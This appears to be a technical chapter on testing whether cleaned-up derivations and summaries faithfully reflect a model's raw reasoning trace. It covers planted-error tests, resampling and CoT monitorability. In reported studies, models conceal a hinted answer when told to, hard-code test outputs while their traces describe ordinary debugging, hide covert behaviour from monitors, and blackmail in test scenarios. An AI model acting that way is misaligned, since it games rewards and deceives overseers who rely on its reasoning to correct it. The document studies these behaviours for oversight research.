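A verifier that sees only the clean derivation can judge whether the argument works, but not whether the model made that argument. To find that out, someone has to compare the derivation with the raw trace. An auditor can do this passage by passage for a single derivation. To learn how a rewriter treats errors in general, a team can plant known errors in traces and count how many survive the rewriting. (Neither test shows whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer.)

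### Six kinds of mismatch

The first example in the table comes from the puzzle about which of 119, 127 and 133 is prime. The others come from the problem of counting the whole numbers n from 1 to 100 for which n(n+1) is divisible by 6.

| Mismatch | In the trace | In the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "119 is 7 × 17 and 133 is 7 × 19, so it must be 127." | "The prime is 127." |
| Silent repair | "Two thirds of 100 is 66.7, so 67. But 100 fails, so 66." | "The numbers 1 to 99 form 33 blocks with two successes each, and 100 fails, so 66." |
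| Invented justification | "Round 66.7 up to 67." | "Round 66.7 up to 67, because a count must be a whole number." |
| Guess stated as a result | "I think two in every three work." | "Two in every three work." |
| Hidden order | "It's probably 66. Let me see why: 33 blocks, two in each." | "There are 33 blocks with two in each, so the count is 66." |
| Sound step spoiled | "6 divides n(n+1) exactly when 3 does." | "6 divides n(n+1) exactly when 3 divides n." |

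An omission is a mismatch only if the argument needs the missing passage. Some instructions make a model likely to omit needed passages. For example, a prompt in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) instructs a model to turn traces into "cheatsheets" of at most seven steps and to "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts". That is reasonable for a collection of reusable methods, but in the puzzle about primes it would remove the whole argument, which consists of the two failed attempts.

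Unlike a silent repair, an invented justification may not improve the derivation. A count must be a whole number, but that doesn't justify rounding up instead of down. The reader now sees a bad reason that does not appear in the trace.

Dropping an "I think" from the trace or reordering its steps doesn't change any mathematical claim, so a verifier won't flag either mismatch. These mismatches matter most to someone overseeing the model, who wants to know whether it was guessing and whether it settled on an answer before it had an argument.

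Changes of order are a particular risk because a rewriter can see the trace's answer and relies on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with their answers and had it write the reasoning. They measured how much more predictable each next word became when the model could see the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end raised this dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale, although the text itself revealed slightly less of the answer. A rewriter may rely on the answer less than their model did, because it has a trace to copy from, but telling it to ignore the answer is still a poor safeguard.

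### A passage-by-passage audit

The audit has five stages.

1. For each step of the derivation, quote the passage of the trace that it restates. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the trace.
2. Mark every step, or part of a step, that has no such passage.
3. Compare the wording. The step may claim more than the passage does, or claim it more confidently.
4. Record where each passage occurs in the trace and where the final answer first appears.
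5. Read the trace from start to finish and look for passages that the answer relies on but that no step reports.

The loose rewrite of the counting trace, from the section on rewriting, is an example of what this test can catch. The trace has nine test cases (t1), a dropped count (t2), the guessed pattern (t3), the rounding up to 67 (t4) and the correction to 66 (t5).

| Step of the derivation | Source in the trace | Finding |
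|---|---|---|
| 1. For n from 1 to 9, six values work | t1 | matches |
| 2a. Whether 6 divides n(n+1) depends only on the remainder of n on division by 6 | none | added |
| 2b. So the pattern continues | t3 | the trace gives no reason |
| 3. The numbers 1 to 99 form 33 groups of three, which gives 66 | none | replaces the rounding in t4 |
| 4. The number 100 fails, so the count is 66 | t5 | the trace subtracts 1 from 67 |

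A verifier would correctly pass all four steps, but the audit flags three of them. The last stage also shows that no step includes t2 or t4. Omitting t2 is harmless, but omitting t4 hides the fact that the model got its 66 from the 67 there.

If the reader only wants a proof, the auditor can keep step 2a and label it as the rewriter's work. For grading or oversight, the auditor should restore the trace's reasoning, including its gaps.

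A model can do much of this testing. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite finished proofs as small modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. They instructed the model not to "repair, optimize, strengthen, or silently fix the proof". A separate model call then compares each module with the original and looks for six faults: a stronger or weaker claim, a missing argument, an added argument, a change in notation, a misreading of the logic, and assumptions that apply too widely or too narrowly. The checker must not judge whether the original is correct. This is a good rule, because a checker that also judged correctness might accept a repair that it should flag.

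The list suits finished proofs, but for raw traces it should also cover the order in which the model reached its results and how confident it was in them. The prompt also allows cosmetic rephrasing, so the checker might well accept a derivation that leaves out an "I think" from the trace.

In one of their examples, a faithful rewrite let the verifier catch an error. A model's solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2 without containing −1 or 2. The rewriter kept both claims as they were, so the error stayed visible. A rewriter that tried to help could have hidden it by strengthening the earlier claim.

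If the checker objects to a module, the rewriter tries again, up to three attempts in all. If the third attempt also fails, the system uses the flawed rewrite anyway. Anyone who needs the derivation to match the trace should at least attach the unresolved objections to it.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested what each stage contributes, using 200 AI-written proofs of contest problems. Leaving out the comparison with the original proof made the system slightly worse at finding errors and cut the cost by about a quarter. The final stage mattered more: a model checks which reported errors are really in the original proof and looks for others. When that model had to accept the reports and only match them to steps of the original, the system did worse than a model given only the original proof.

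On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors, a single run of the full system found 66 percent of the errors, compared with 54 percent for direct reading. About the same share of each method's reports were right (77 and 76 percent). This is some of the best evidence that a rewrite can help a verifier, although the originals were finished proofs rather than raw traces. It also suggests that a sensible way to use an imperfect rewrite is to search it for errors and then grade the original.

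Another way to audit a translation is to translate it back. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, built for a university linear algebra course. A model that can't see the student's text then translates the Lean back into words, and the student compares the two versions. In sessions with the system, 23 students recognised 83 percent of the steps that experts considered unfaithful translations.

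In three cases, students missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the system had proved the altered claim and marked the step green. They tended to look first at the steps with error messages. An auditor should therefore compare the texts before seeing the verifier's verdict. The comparison is also harder for an auditor, because these students knew what they had meant.

### How to run a planted-error test

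An audit of ordinary derivations can't easily show how often a rewriter repairs errors, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. A planted-error test avoids this problem.

The tester starts with a trace whose argument is sound and picks a step that the answer depends on. Lee and colleagues found in *ReasoningFlow* that most errors in traces play no part in deriving the answer, so an error inserted at a random step would often be one that the rewriter is right to leave out.

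Suppose a trace of the counting problem contains the full proof, including the step "n or n + 1 is even, so 2 divides n(n+1)". The tester changes this to "n is even, so 2 divides n(n+1)". The conclusion is still true, but the reason is false when n is odd. The rewriter can then respond in four ways.

| Outcome | What the derivation contains |
|---|---|
| Kept | "n is even, so 2 divides n(n+1)." |
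| Flagged | "n is even (false for odd n, but so in the trace), so 2 divides n(n+1)." |
| Repaired | "n or n + 1 is even, so 2 divides n(n+1)." |
| Dropped | "2 divides n(n+1)." |

The silent repair rate is the fraction of planted errors that the rewriter repairs without a note. A repair with a note counts as flagged. Dropped errors need a separate count, because a strict verifier may detect the missing reason while a lenient one fills it in. The rewriter should also process the unaltered trace, to measure how often it introduces an error into a sound step.

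Small tests give only rough rates. If a rewriter silently repairs 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for its repair rate runs from about 22 to 40 percent.

The tester also has to confirm that each planted error is really an error. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an automatic edit that changed "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which is also true. The errors should vary in kind, including missing reasons and unproved patterns, because a rewriter that copies a wrong number may still fill a gap in the reasoning. It is best to avoid well-known problems, since the rewriter may have memorized the published solution.

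### What published tests have found

Few published tests plant errors in reasoning and then measure what happens to them when the reasoning is summarized or rewritten in plain language. The best evidence comes from related tasks, mostly translation into Lean.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, ran the closest equivalent to this test. They made 2,637 single edits to written solutions of competition problems and had seven models translate the edited solutions into Lean 4. Some edits changed a number. For example, if a solution goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the edit might change 14 to 16. Others reversed a symbol, such as ≥ to ≤, or deleted the reason for a step but kept its conclusion. A language model then judged whether each translation followed the edited text or went back to the original.

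The table shows how often four of the systems undid an edit to a proof, as a percentage of the cases the judge could classify. The problems come from miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. ProofBridge and *ProofFlow* (2025) were built to translate proofs, and ProofFlow maps the dependencies between steps before it translates them.

| System | Changed number restored | Reversed symbol restored | Deleted reason replaced |
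|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95.9 | 91.7 | 78.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 94.7 | 91.7 | 81.5 |
| ProofBridge | 60.6 | 55.1 | 86.4 |
| ProofFlow | 67.4 | 73.0 | 71.4 |

One edited solution included an instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge's translation proved that 4 = 2². Gemini-3.1-Pro usually restored the original even when the edit was in the theorem statement, which suggests that it recognised the problems or worked them out again.

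These rates are probably higher than they would be for a rewriter working on a real trace. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and a false step makes that difficult. A single edit also leaves the rest of the solution unchanged, so the original value is often easy to recover from the next line. A reasoning model that makes a real mistake may instead carry the wrong value forward.

A rewriter can also appear faithful on this test because it failed to write a proof. Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, one of the smaller models, left 42.6 percent of the deleted reasons on miniF2F unfilled, the best result of the seven models. But in about two thirds of those cases it had written no proof, and without them its score falls to 12.9 percent. An error should count as kept only if the rewrite also contains the rest of the argument.

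Cornish and colleagues got a more encouraging result for general-purpose models. They took 12,784 valid steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-5.2 write an invalid version of each. Eight systems translated the steps into Lean statements, without proofs, and a separate program tried to prove or refute every statement. If the Lean statement for an invalid step is provable, the translator must have changed the meaning, so no language model has to judge the translations. The share of invalid steps with provable translations is therefore a minimum rate at which translators silently corrected errors, apart from the roughly 2 percent of these steps that may have been valid after all.

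The corrections can be hard to spot. In one step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5, the planted error changed a 45 to 51. One translator then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any claim about such an x is vacuously true, including the false one. When the step had the correct 45, the same translator declared x to be a real number.

The four systems trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the most reliable of them on valid steps, corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often.

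Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in one study and fairly well in the other. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles, whereas Cornish and colleagues asked only for a statement of what the step claims. If so, a rewriter is more likely to preserve errors when it is told to report the argument than when it is told to produce one that works. This is another reason to avoid prompts like OPV's, which tells the rewriter to leave no logical gaps.

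Guo and colleagues offer a useful comparison because they studied real student errors. Experts found that the system had translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully (19 percent), compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2 percent). In 12 cases, the system had corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose that made it impossible to multiply two matrices. The model was prompted to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but it had to fix these mistakes before Lean would accept the statement.

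Models can make repairs even when asked only to copy. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak et al., 2026) tested how 15 systems transcribed page images in which the letters inside some words had been scrambled. On English pages, olmOCR-2-7B restored the correct spelling of 59 percent of the scrambled words, Qwen3.5-4B restored 27 percent, and Gemini-3-Flash restored none. Errors also became more common in the unaltered words, up to seven times as common for one model. Spelling differs greatly from mathematical reasoning, but the variation between systems is a good reason to test each rewriter rather than assume that it makes repairs at the same rate as another. The errors in unaltered words are a reason to check the correct steps of an altered trace as well.

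### A worked error budget

The rates in this example are assumed. Of 1,000 traces that reach the correct answer, 70 contain a flawed argument, in line with the OPV audit's estimate of about 7 percent. The rewriter silently repairs 30 percent of the flawed arguments and reproduces all the others accurately. The verifier catches 80 percent of the invalid derivations and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the valid ones.

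| Argument in the trace | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 930 | 883.5 | 46.5 |
| Flawed, silently repaired | 21 | 20.0 | 1.1 |
| Flawed, reproduced | 49 | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 913.3 | 86.8 |

The verifier accepts about 913 derivations. Some 10 of them (1.1 percent) are invalid, and about 30 (3.3 percent) come from flawed reasoning.

For a reader who wants to trust a derivation, the relevant figure is 1.1 percent, because the 20 repaired derivations are good proofs and this reader doesn't care who supplied the missing part.

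Someone who grades or trains the model needs the 3.3 percent, the share of accepted derivations for which the model would get undeserved credit. An overseer needs to know how many flawed traces escape notice. About 30 of the 70 flawed traces, more than two fifths, end in an accepted derivation. More than half of the rejected derivations are valid, so they are not a clean sample of bad reasoning.

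Even if the verifier rejected every invalid derivation, 2.2 percent of the derivations it accepted would still come from flawed reasoning, because the rewriter had removed the flaws before verification.

Changing the repair rate while keeping the other assumptions shows why a team should measure both figures.

| Flawed arguments silently repaired | Accepted derivations that are invalid | Accepted derivations from flawed reasoning |
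|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 6.5% |

As the rewriter repairs more errors, more of its derivations are valid, but they record the model's reasoning less faithfully. A team that tracks only validity would see steady improvement and might even choose the rewriter with the highest rate of silent repair.

The budget also assumes that the rewriter never damages a sound argument. Suppose instead that it altered 1.7 percent of sound steps, the rate at which the system in *LeanSide* translated correct steps unfaithfully. If the alterations were independent, a seven-step derivation would have about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one. Roughly 107 of the 930 sound arguments would then contain an altered step, though many of the altered steps might still be valid.

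### Summaries that AI companies display

Customers can't compare a derivation with the raw trace if their provider shows only a summary, as OpenAI and Google did when Chen and colleagues surveyed them. The summary is also a rewrite and can contain any of the six kinds of mismatch.

If a customer then has another model turn the summary into a clean derivation, errors can disappear in either rewrite. Suppose each rewrite silently repaired 30 percent of the flawed arguments that reached it. Together they would repair 51 percent, or about 36 of the 70 in the example. The customer's audit could reveal only the repairs made in the second rewrite, because the summary used as the source would already contain the earlier ones.

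The customer can still run a planted-error test on its own rewriter, using traces from a model that shows them in full. Only the provider can test the summaries, since it alone has both the traces and the system that summarises them.

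## Testing whether the derivation matches the computation behind the answer

A derivation can match the raw trace line by line and still misrepresent what the answer depended on, because the trace may misrepresent it too. For example, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, for the area of the region defined by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. The model rearranged the equation, completed the squares to get (x + 4)² + (y − 1)² = 25, read off a radius of 5 and answered 25π. They then asked again, but added to the prompt that an expert had given the answer as 25π and told the model not to mention this. It wrote four steps equivalent to those in its first response, all valid and linked in the same way.

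A verifier would pass both solutions, and an audit of the text would find nothing missing from either. Only an experiment on the model can show whether the tip influenced the second. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such unfaithfulness the most important limitation of reading chains of thought as reports of a model's internal reasoning.

Passages in a trace can also influence the answer even when the argument for it doesn't need them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) examines a model's attempt to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 (0110) starts with a zero that isn't counted. The model was heading for 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated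 that this takes 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found the leading zero. A clean derivation needs only the conversion and the count, so it would omit the wrong answer and the conflict that led the model to check its work.

### Deleting or altering a step

The simplest test is to change one step and see whether the answer changes. The tester has to make the change in the raw trace, because the derivation is written after the model has answered and so can't have caused the answer. The passage-by-passage audit in the previous section identifies which passage to change for each step of the derivation.

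In the counting problem, the model guesses that two in every three values of n work. The tester could change this to "one in every three" and let the model continue. If the model ends near 33, the answer depended on the guess. If it still answers 66 without comment, the answer probably came from somewhere else, and version A is not faithful even though it reports the trace accurately. The model might also correct the guess because it conflicts with the nine test cases, in which case the tester learns little about the original run. Xiong and colleagues found that models often ignore a planted step.

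*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) automates the deletion test. The method removes each part of the prompt and the trace in turn, then recalculates the probability the reasoning model assigns to each later step as originally written. A linear model converts the changes in probability into a score for each step's influence on each later one. A 200-step trace requires slightly more than 200 passes over the text, without generating any new text. The method was tested with four open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic. On school arithmetic, its scores matched the models' behaviour up to 15 to 30 percent better than those from an earlier method by Bogdan and colleagues.

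That earlier method leaves the sentence in place but blocks the model's attention to it, so the sentence can't directly affect later text. In the base-16 problem, the method linked the model's decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the later sentences where the model notes the conflict and explains the mistake. The abandoned answer therefore influenced the later text, although the final argument doesn't use it. Blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state, and the results agreed only modestly with those from resampling (average correlation 0.20).

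Both methods keep the later steps unchanged, so they can't show what the model would have written without the missing step. It might have found another route or written the same thing again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) handles this repetition by resampling the continuation until the content no longer returns and counting the attempts. Without that precaution, a step that the model always restores could look unimportant. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits to the trace also had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

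### Resampling from each point

In a resampling test, the tester cuts the trace at some point, lets the model continue from there many times, and records the final answers. Doing this before and after a step shows how much the step changed the probability of each answer.

Bogdan and colleagues collected 100 continuations at each sentence of 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The traces came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each sentence, they compared the answers that followed it with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning in the same place. Plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did.

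Bogdan and colleagues got a different ranking from a test that needs less compute, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effect, and the test didn't detect the turning point in the base-16 problem. This makes sense, because a good plan can make the right answer likely long before the model has the numbers to state it. A clean derivation consists mainly of calculations and facts, so it may keep everything the answer requires and still omit much of what influenced the model. The main evidence for this ranking comes from only 20 traces by one model, though they also applied their techniques to other reasoning models.

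Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran a larger resampling study. Let V(s) be the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text s, and let Q(s, a) be the same chance after it has added the step a. The *advantage* of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning trace contained two similar doubts 85 steps apart. The first, that there might be an error in the problem setup, left the chance unchanged. The second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent, an advantage of 0.42.

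The study used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with their thinking mode off, on 180 mathematics problems from school arithmetic to AIME. Du and colleagues collected only 50 continuations at every step, so a true chance of 50 percent can easily be estimated as 36 or 64 percent. They therefore looked for lasting jumps along the whole response instead of comparing neighbouring steps. They called a step *consequential* if it very probably moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the smallest model's responses, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential. Even at 50 continuations per step, a 200-step trace requires 10,000 of them, so resampling takes far more compute than deletion.

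A step with no measured advantage can still be essential. Du and colleagues point out that a strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from every starting point, because it does any missing calculation when needed. Each calculation then has an advantage of zero, even though getting one wrong might make the answer wrong.

The same caution applies to their conclusion that, with thinking mode on, more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". The smallest model was more likely than not to succeed at every point in 61 percent of its responses with thinking mode on, compared with 24 percent with it off. But the chance of success at the start already depends on the reasoning that follows, so a model that reliably works out the answer would produce the same pattern as one that had it from the beginning.

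### Whether a reader can pick out the steps that mattered

Anyone who cleans up a trace has to judge from the text which steps matter. Du and colleagues tested how accurately language models make this judgment, so the results may not carry over to people.

They first asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to estimate each step's advantage from the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the resampling data, on a combined measure of precision and recall. They then trained the same four models on resampling results and looked at the 0.5 percent of steps that each ranked highest.

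| Final answer of the response | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The good result for wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because the turning point in those responses was often the step that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. For right answers, the trained readers did several times better than chance but still missed most of what resampling could detect.

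People mostly want clean derivations of right answers, so the second row is more relevant. A labeller can judge which steps an argument needs, because the logic is in the text. But these readers could seldom tell which steps had changed the course of the model's reasoning, so we should not expect a rewriter or a selection program to make a derivation faithful by reading alone.

Resampling can also reveal reasoning that had no effect on the outcome. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 personal stories whose author most people had judged to be in the wrong. Adding a cue that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 percent and lowered the share of responses with any consequential step from 58 to 15 percent. So in most responses with the cue, the verdict was nearly certain before the reasoning started. A derivation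 extracted from such a trace might accurately report reasons that hadn't affected the verdict.

### Giving the model only the derivation

In another test, the tester gives the model the problem and the clean derivation, without the trace or the line that states the answer, and checks whether the model still gives the original answer. The tester also needs to give the model the problem alone, because a model that can solve it unaided may pass with any derivation.

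If a model reaches the same answer when given only the derivation, the derivation is enough to produce that answer. This test helps check the extraction, since a derivation missing a necessary step will sometimes fail it. But passing doesn't show that the model used this argument the first time. A capable model will answer 66 when given version B of the counting solution, which proves the pattern from remainders, and it would do the same with a textbook proof. If the original run extended a pattern from nine cases, neither proof played any part in it.

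Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test by removing all off-path steps from solutions and having the models answer again using only the remaining steps. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and test. The exceptions were drops of 3.3 and 1.3 points on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. These are net changes, so answers that switched from right to wrong could have been offset by others that switched from wrong to right.

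The solutions were also much tidier than raw traces, because they came from models without a separate thinking phase and the prompt asked for 3 to 10 numbered steps. Abandoned branches in long traces may influence the answer more, since Feng and colleagues found that removing them from incorrect traces substantially raised accuracy.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) precisely defines what a faithful trace needs. P denotes the prompt, C the trace and A the answer.

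- The trace is *sufficient* if H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace.
- It is *complete* if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, which means that the prompt contains almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the trace.
- It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer.

Completeness fails, for example, when a hint in the prompt changes the answer but the trace stays nearly the same. Jia and colleagues state that sufficiency doesn't imply reliance on the trace, because a model can answer from the prompt and also write a plausible justification.

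They describe the three properties as logically independent, but the first two are linked, since I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). A trace that leaves no doubt about the answer is therefore complete. This is a problem when the definitions are applied to clean derivations, which nearly always end in a definite answer. If a model copies 25π from a tip and writes a flawless derivation around it, the text is both sufficient and complete. Only a test of necessity, which requires an experiment, can distinguish this case from one in which the calculation produced the answer.

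Exact tests of necessity take too much computation to run throughout training, so Jia and colleagues estimate it from gradients, which indicate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace and in the prompt. To validate their measures, they compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models rated whether the traces acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4 percent of cases, and those of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in 54.3 percent. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the expected order, while another measure of necessity, based on hiding the trace from the model as it answers, ranked them in reverse. This is weak support for the gradient measures, because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

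In a more direct experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic prompts containing a hint that was right three quarters of the time. They changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared how much each change shifted the answer. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, changes to the prompt increasingly affected the answer more than changes to the trace. The model was learning to use the hint in the prompt directly, and its traces seldom mentioned this.

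They partly corrected this by changing how the model learns. In their most consistent method, only the trace's tokens directly shape the update to the model's weights. They tested it on Gemma models rewarded for repairing faulty programs so that they passed tests included in the prompt. The models soon learned to pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, which fails on hidden tests. After ordinary training, this trick almost never appeared in the traces, which described generic debugging instead. After training with the modified method, it appeared in most of them. The models still cheated, but a derivation faithful to such a trace would at least include the hard-coding.

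The improvement carried over to hints that did not appear in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems, using either the modified method or the ordinary one, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The model followed the hints about as often after either method. When it followed a hint after modified training, about 90 percent of its traces reflected the hint in some way, whereas such traces became rarer as ordinary training went on.

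### Dependence inside and outside the argument

Liu and colleagues measure how much of a model's dependence on its earlier steps the written argument accounts for. They calculate the model's predictions for the words of each step three times: with all the earlier steps, with only the step's minimal support set, and with the problem alone. The gap between the first two sets of predictions is the dependence beyond the support set, D₁. The gap between the last two is the dependence on the support set, D₂. They also separate the steps that lead to the answer, including the answer itself, from the off-path steps. The total dependence then has four parts:

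D = D₁(leading) + D₁(off-path) + D₂(leading) + D₂(off-path)

*Unfaithfulness* is the share of D in the two D₁ terms, and *inefficiency* is the share in the two off-path terms.

In one of their examples, the task is to find f(0), given that f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x for every x. Setting x = 0 gives 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0, and setting x = 1 gives f(1) + f(2) = 1/2, so f(0) = −1/4. The model also tried x = 2 and x = −1 but never used the results. Those two substitutions follow from the problem alone, so their support sets are empty. The model's wording of them still depended on the steps before them, and this dependence, all of which belongs to D₁(off-path), made up 32 percent of the total.

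The study covered five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and the Wikipedia questions. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, unfaithfulness averaged about 19 percent and inefficiency about 8 percent. These figures depend on graphs drawn by a model, but three different labellers agreed closely on these short solutions (F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95).

Liu and colleagues secretly supplied the answer in the prompt, as in the circle problem, to check that the scores detect hidden influence. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent on MATH, from 2.9 to 6.2 percent on the harder mathematics set, and from 5.5 to 7.7 percent on the Wikipedia questions. In the circle problem, it rose from almost zero to 12.5 percent, although the argument stayed valid and its graph didn't change. But the score responds to the supplied answer only indirectly, because that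 answer is in the prompt and D counts only dependence on earlier steps. If a model took its answer directly from the prompt or from memory, there would be hardly any dependence on earlier steps for the score to divide up.

Neither score is consistently related to correctness. Liu and colleagues compared wrong and right answers using Cliff's delta, which is 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, −1 if every wrong answer scores lower, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. For Qwen3-30B's overall unfaithfulness, delta was 0.19 and 0.15 on the two mathematics sets but −0.18 on the Wikipedia questions. For inefficiency, it was below 0.1 on all three, though it reached 0.31 on MATH when the model chose its own format. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that the written argument accounts for it. The unfaithfulness of the final answer was more closely related to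 the model's uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

### Reasoning written in the visible output

When a provider hides the trace, a customer can ask the model to reason in its visible output and extract a derivation from that. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (ICML 2026) compares this visible reasoning with hidden thinking in six open and commercial models. The two differ systematically in features such as checking and exploratory backtracking, and the differences grow on harder problems.

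Visible reasoning was also a poor substitute for hidden thinking in oversight, because models that knew they were being monitored concealed covert behaviour better in their visible reasoning than in their hidden thinking. A derivation extracted from visible reasoning can still be a good proof, but an overseer who relies on it could miss covert behaviour.

### Whether a proof's origin matters

One objection to all these tests is that people can accept a valid proof without knowing how it was found. The shortened Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains arguments that the original lacked, but the theorem is just as certain.

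The reply is right for someone who only wants to trust a conclusion, provided that the check is decisive. If the verifier is fallible, a derivation's origin is still evidence of whether it is valid. The verifier from the error budget in the previous section accepts 20 percent of invalid derivations and rejects 5 percent of valid ones. If 7 percent of the derivations it receives are invalid, 1.6 percent of those it accepts will be invalid. If half of them are invalid, perhaps because a model wrote them to justify answers from unreliable hints, 17 percent of those it accepts will be. The reader therefore needs some idea of how reliable the source of the derivations is, though not the history of each one.

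The reply works for grading a proof as a finished piece of work, as a mathematics contest does, but it fails when the grade becomes a training reward, because the reward also reinforces any guessing that came before the proof.

The reply fails altogether when the goal is to oversee a model. Both solutions to the circle problem are valid, but in the second the model followed an instruction to conceal a tip. The proof that the area is 25π doesn't show an overseer whether the model relies on such tips, which matters because the next one may be wrong, or whether it will hide them on request.

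*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes the more moderate position that a trace can be a valuable safety layer without representing the reasoning completely. It adds that models can't succeed on some tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) similarly separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which requires only that someone can detect the relevant property from the model's output. These are good reasons to read raw traces but much weaker reasons to rely on clean derivations, because cleaning removes asides, doubts and abandoned plans, which may be the passages that reveal the relevant property.

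Even in a raw trace, a revealing sentence may not cause what the model does next. Macar resampled traces from test scenarios in which models sometimes blackmail someone, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the models did so. Training a model to stop writing such sentences would therefore probably do little to prevent the blackmail, and would remove a warning sign.
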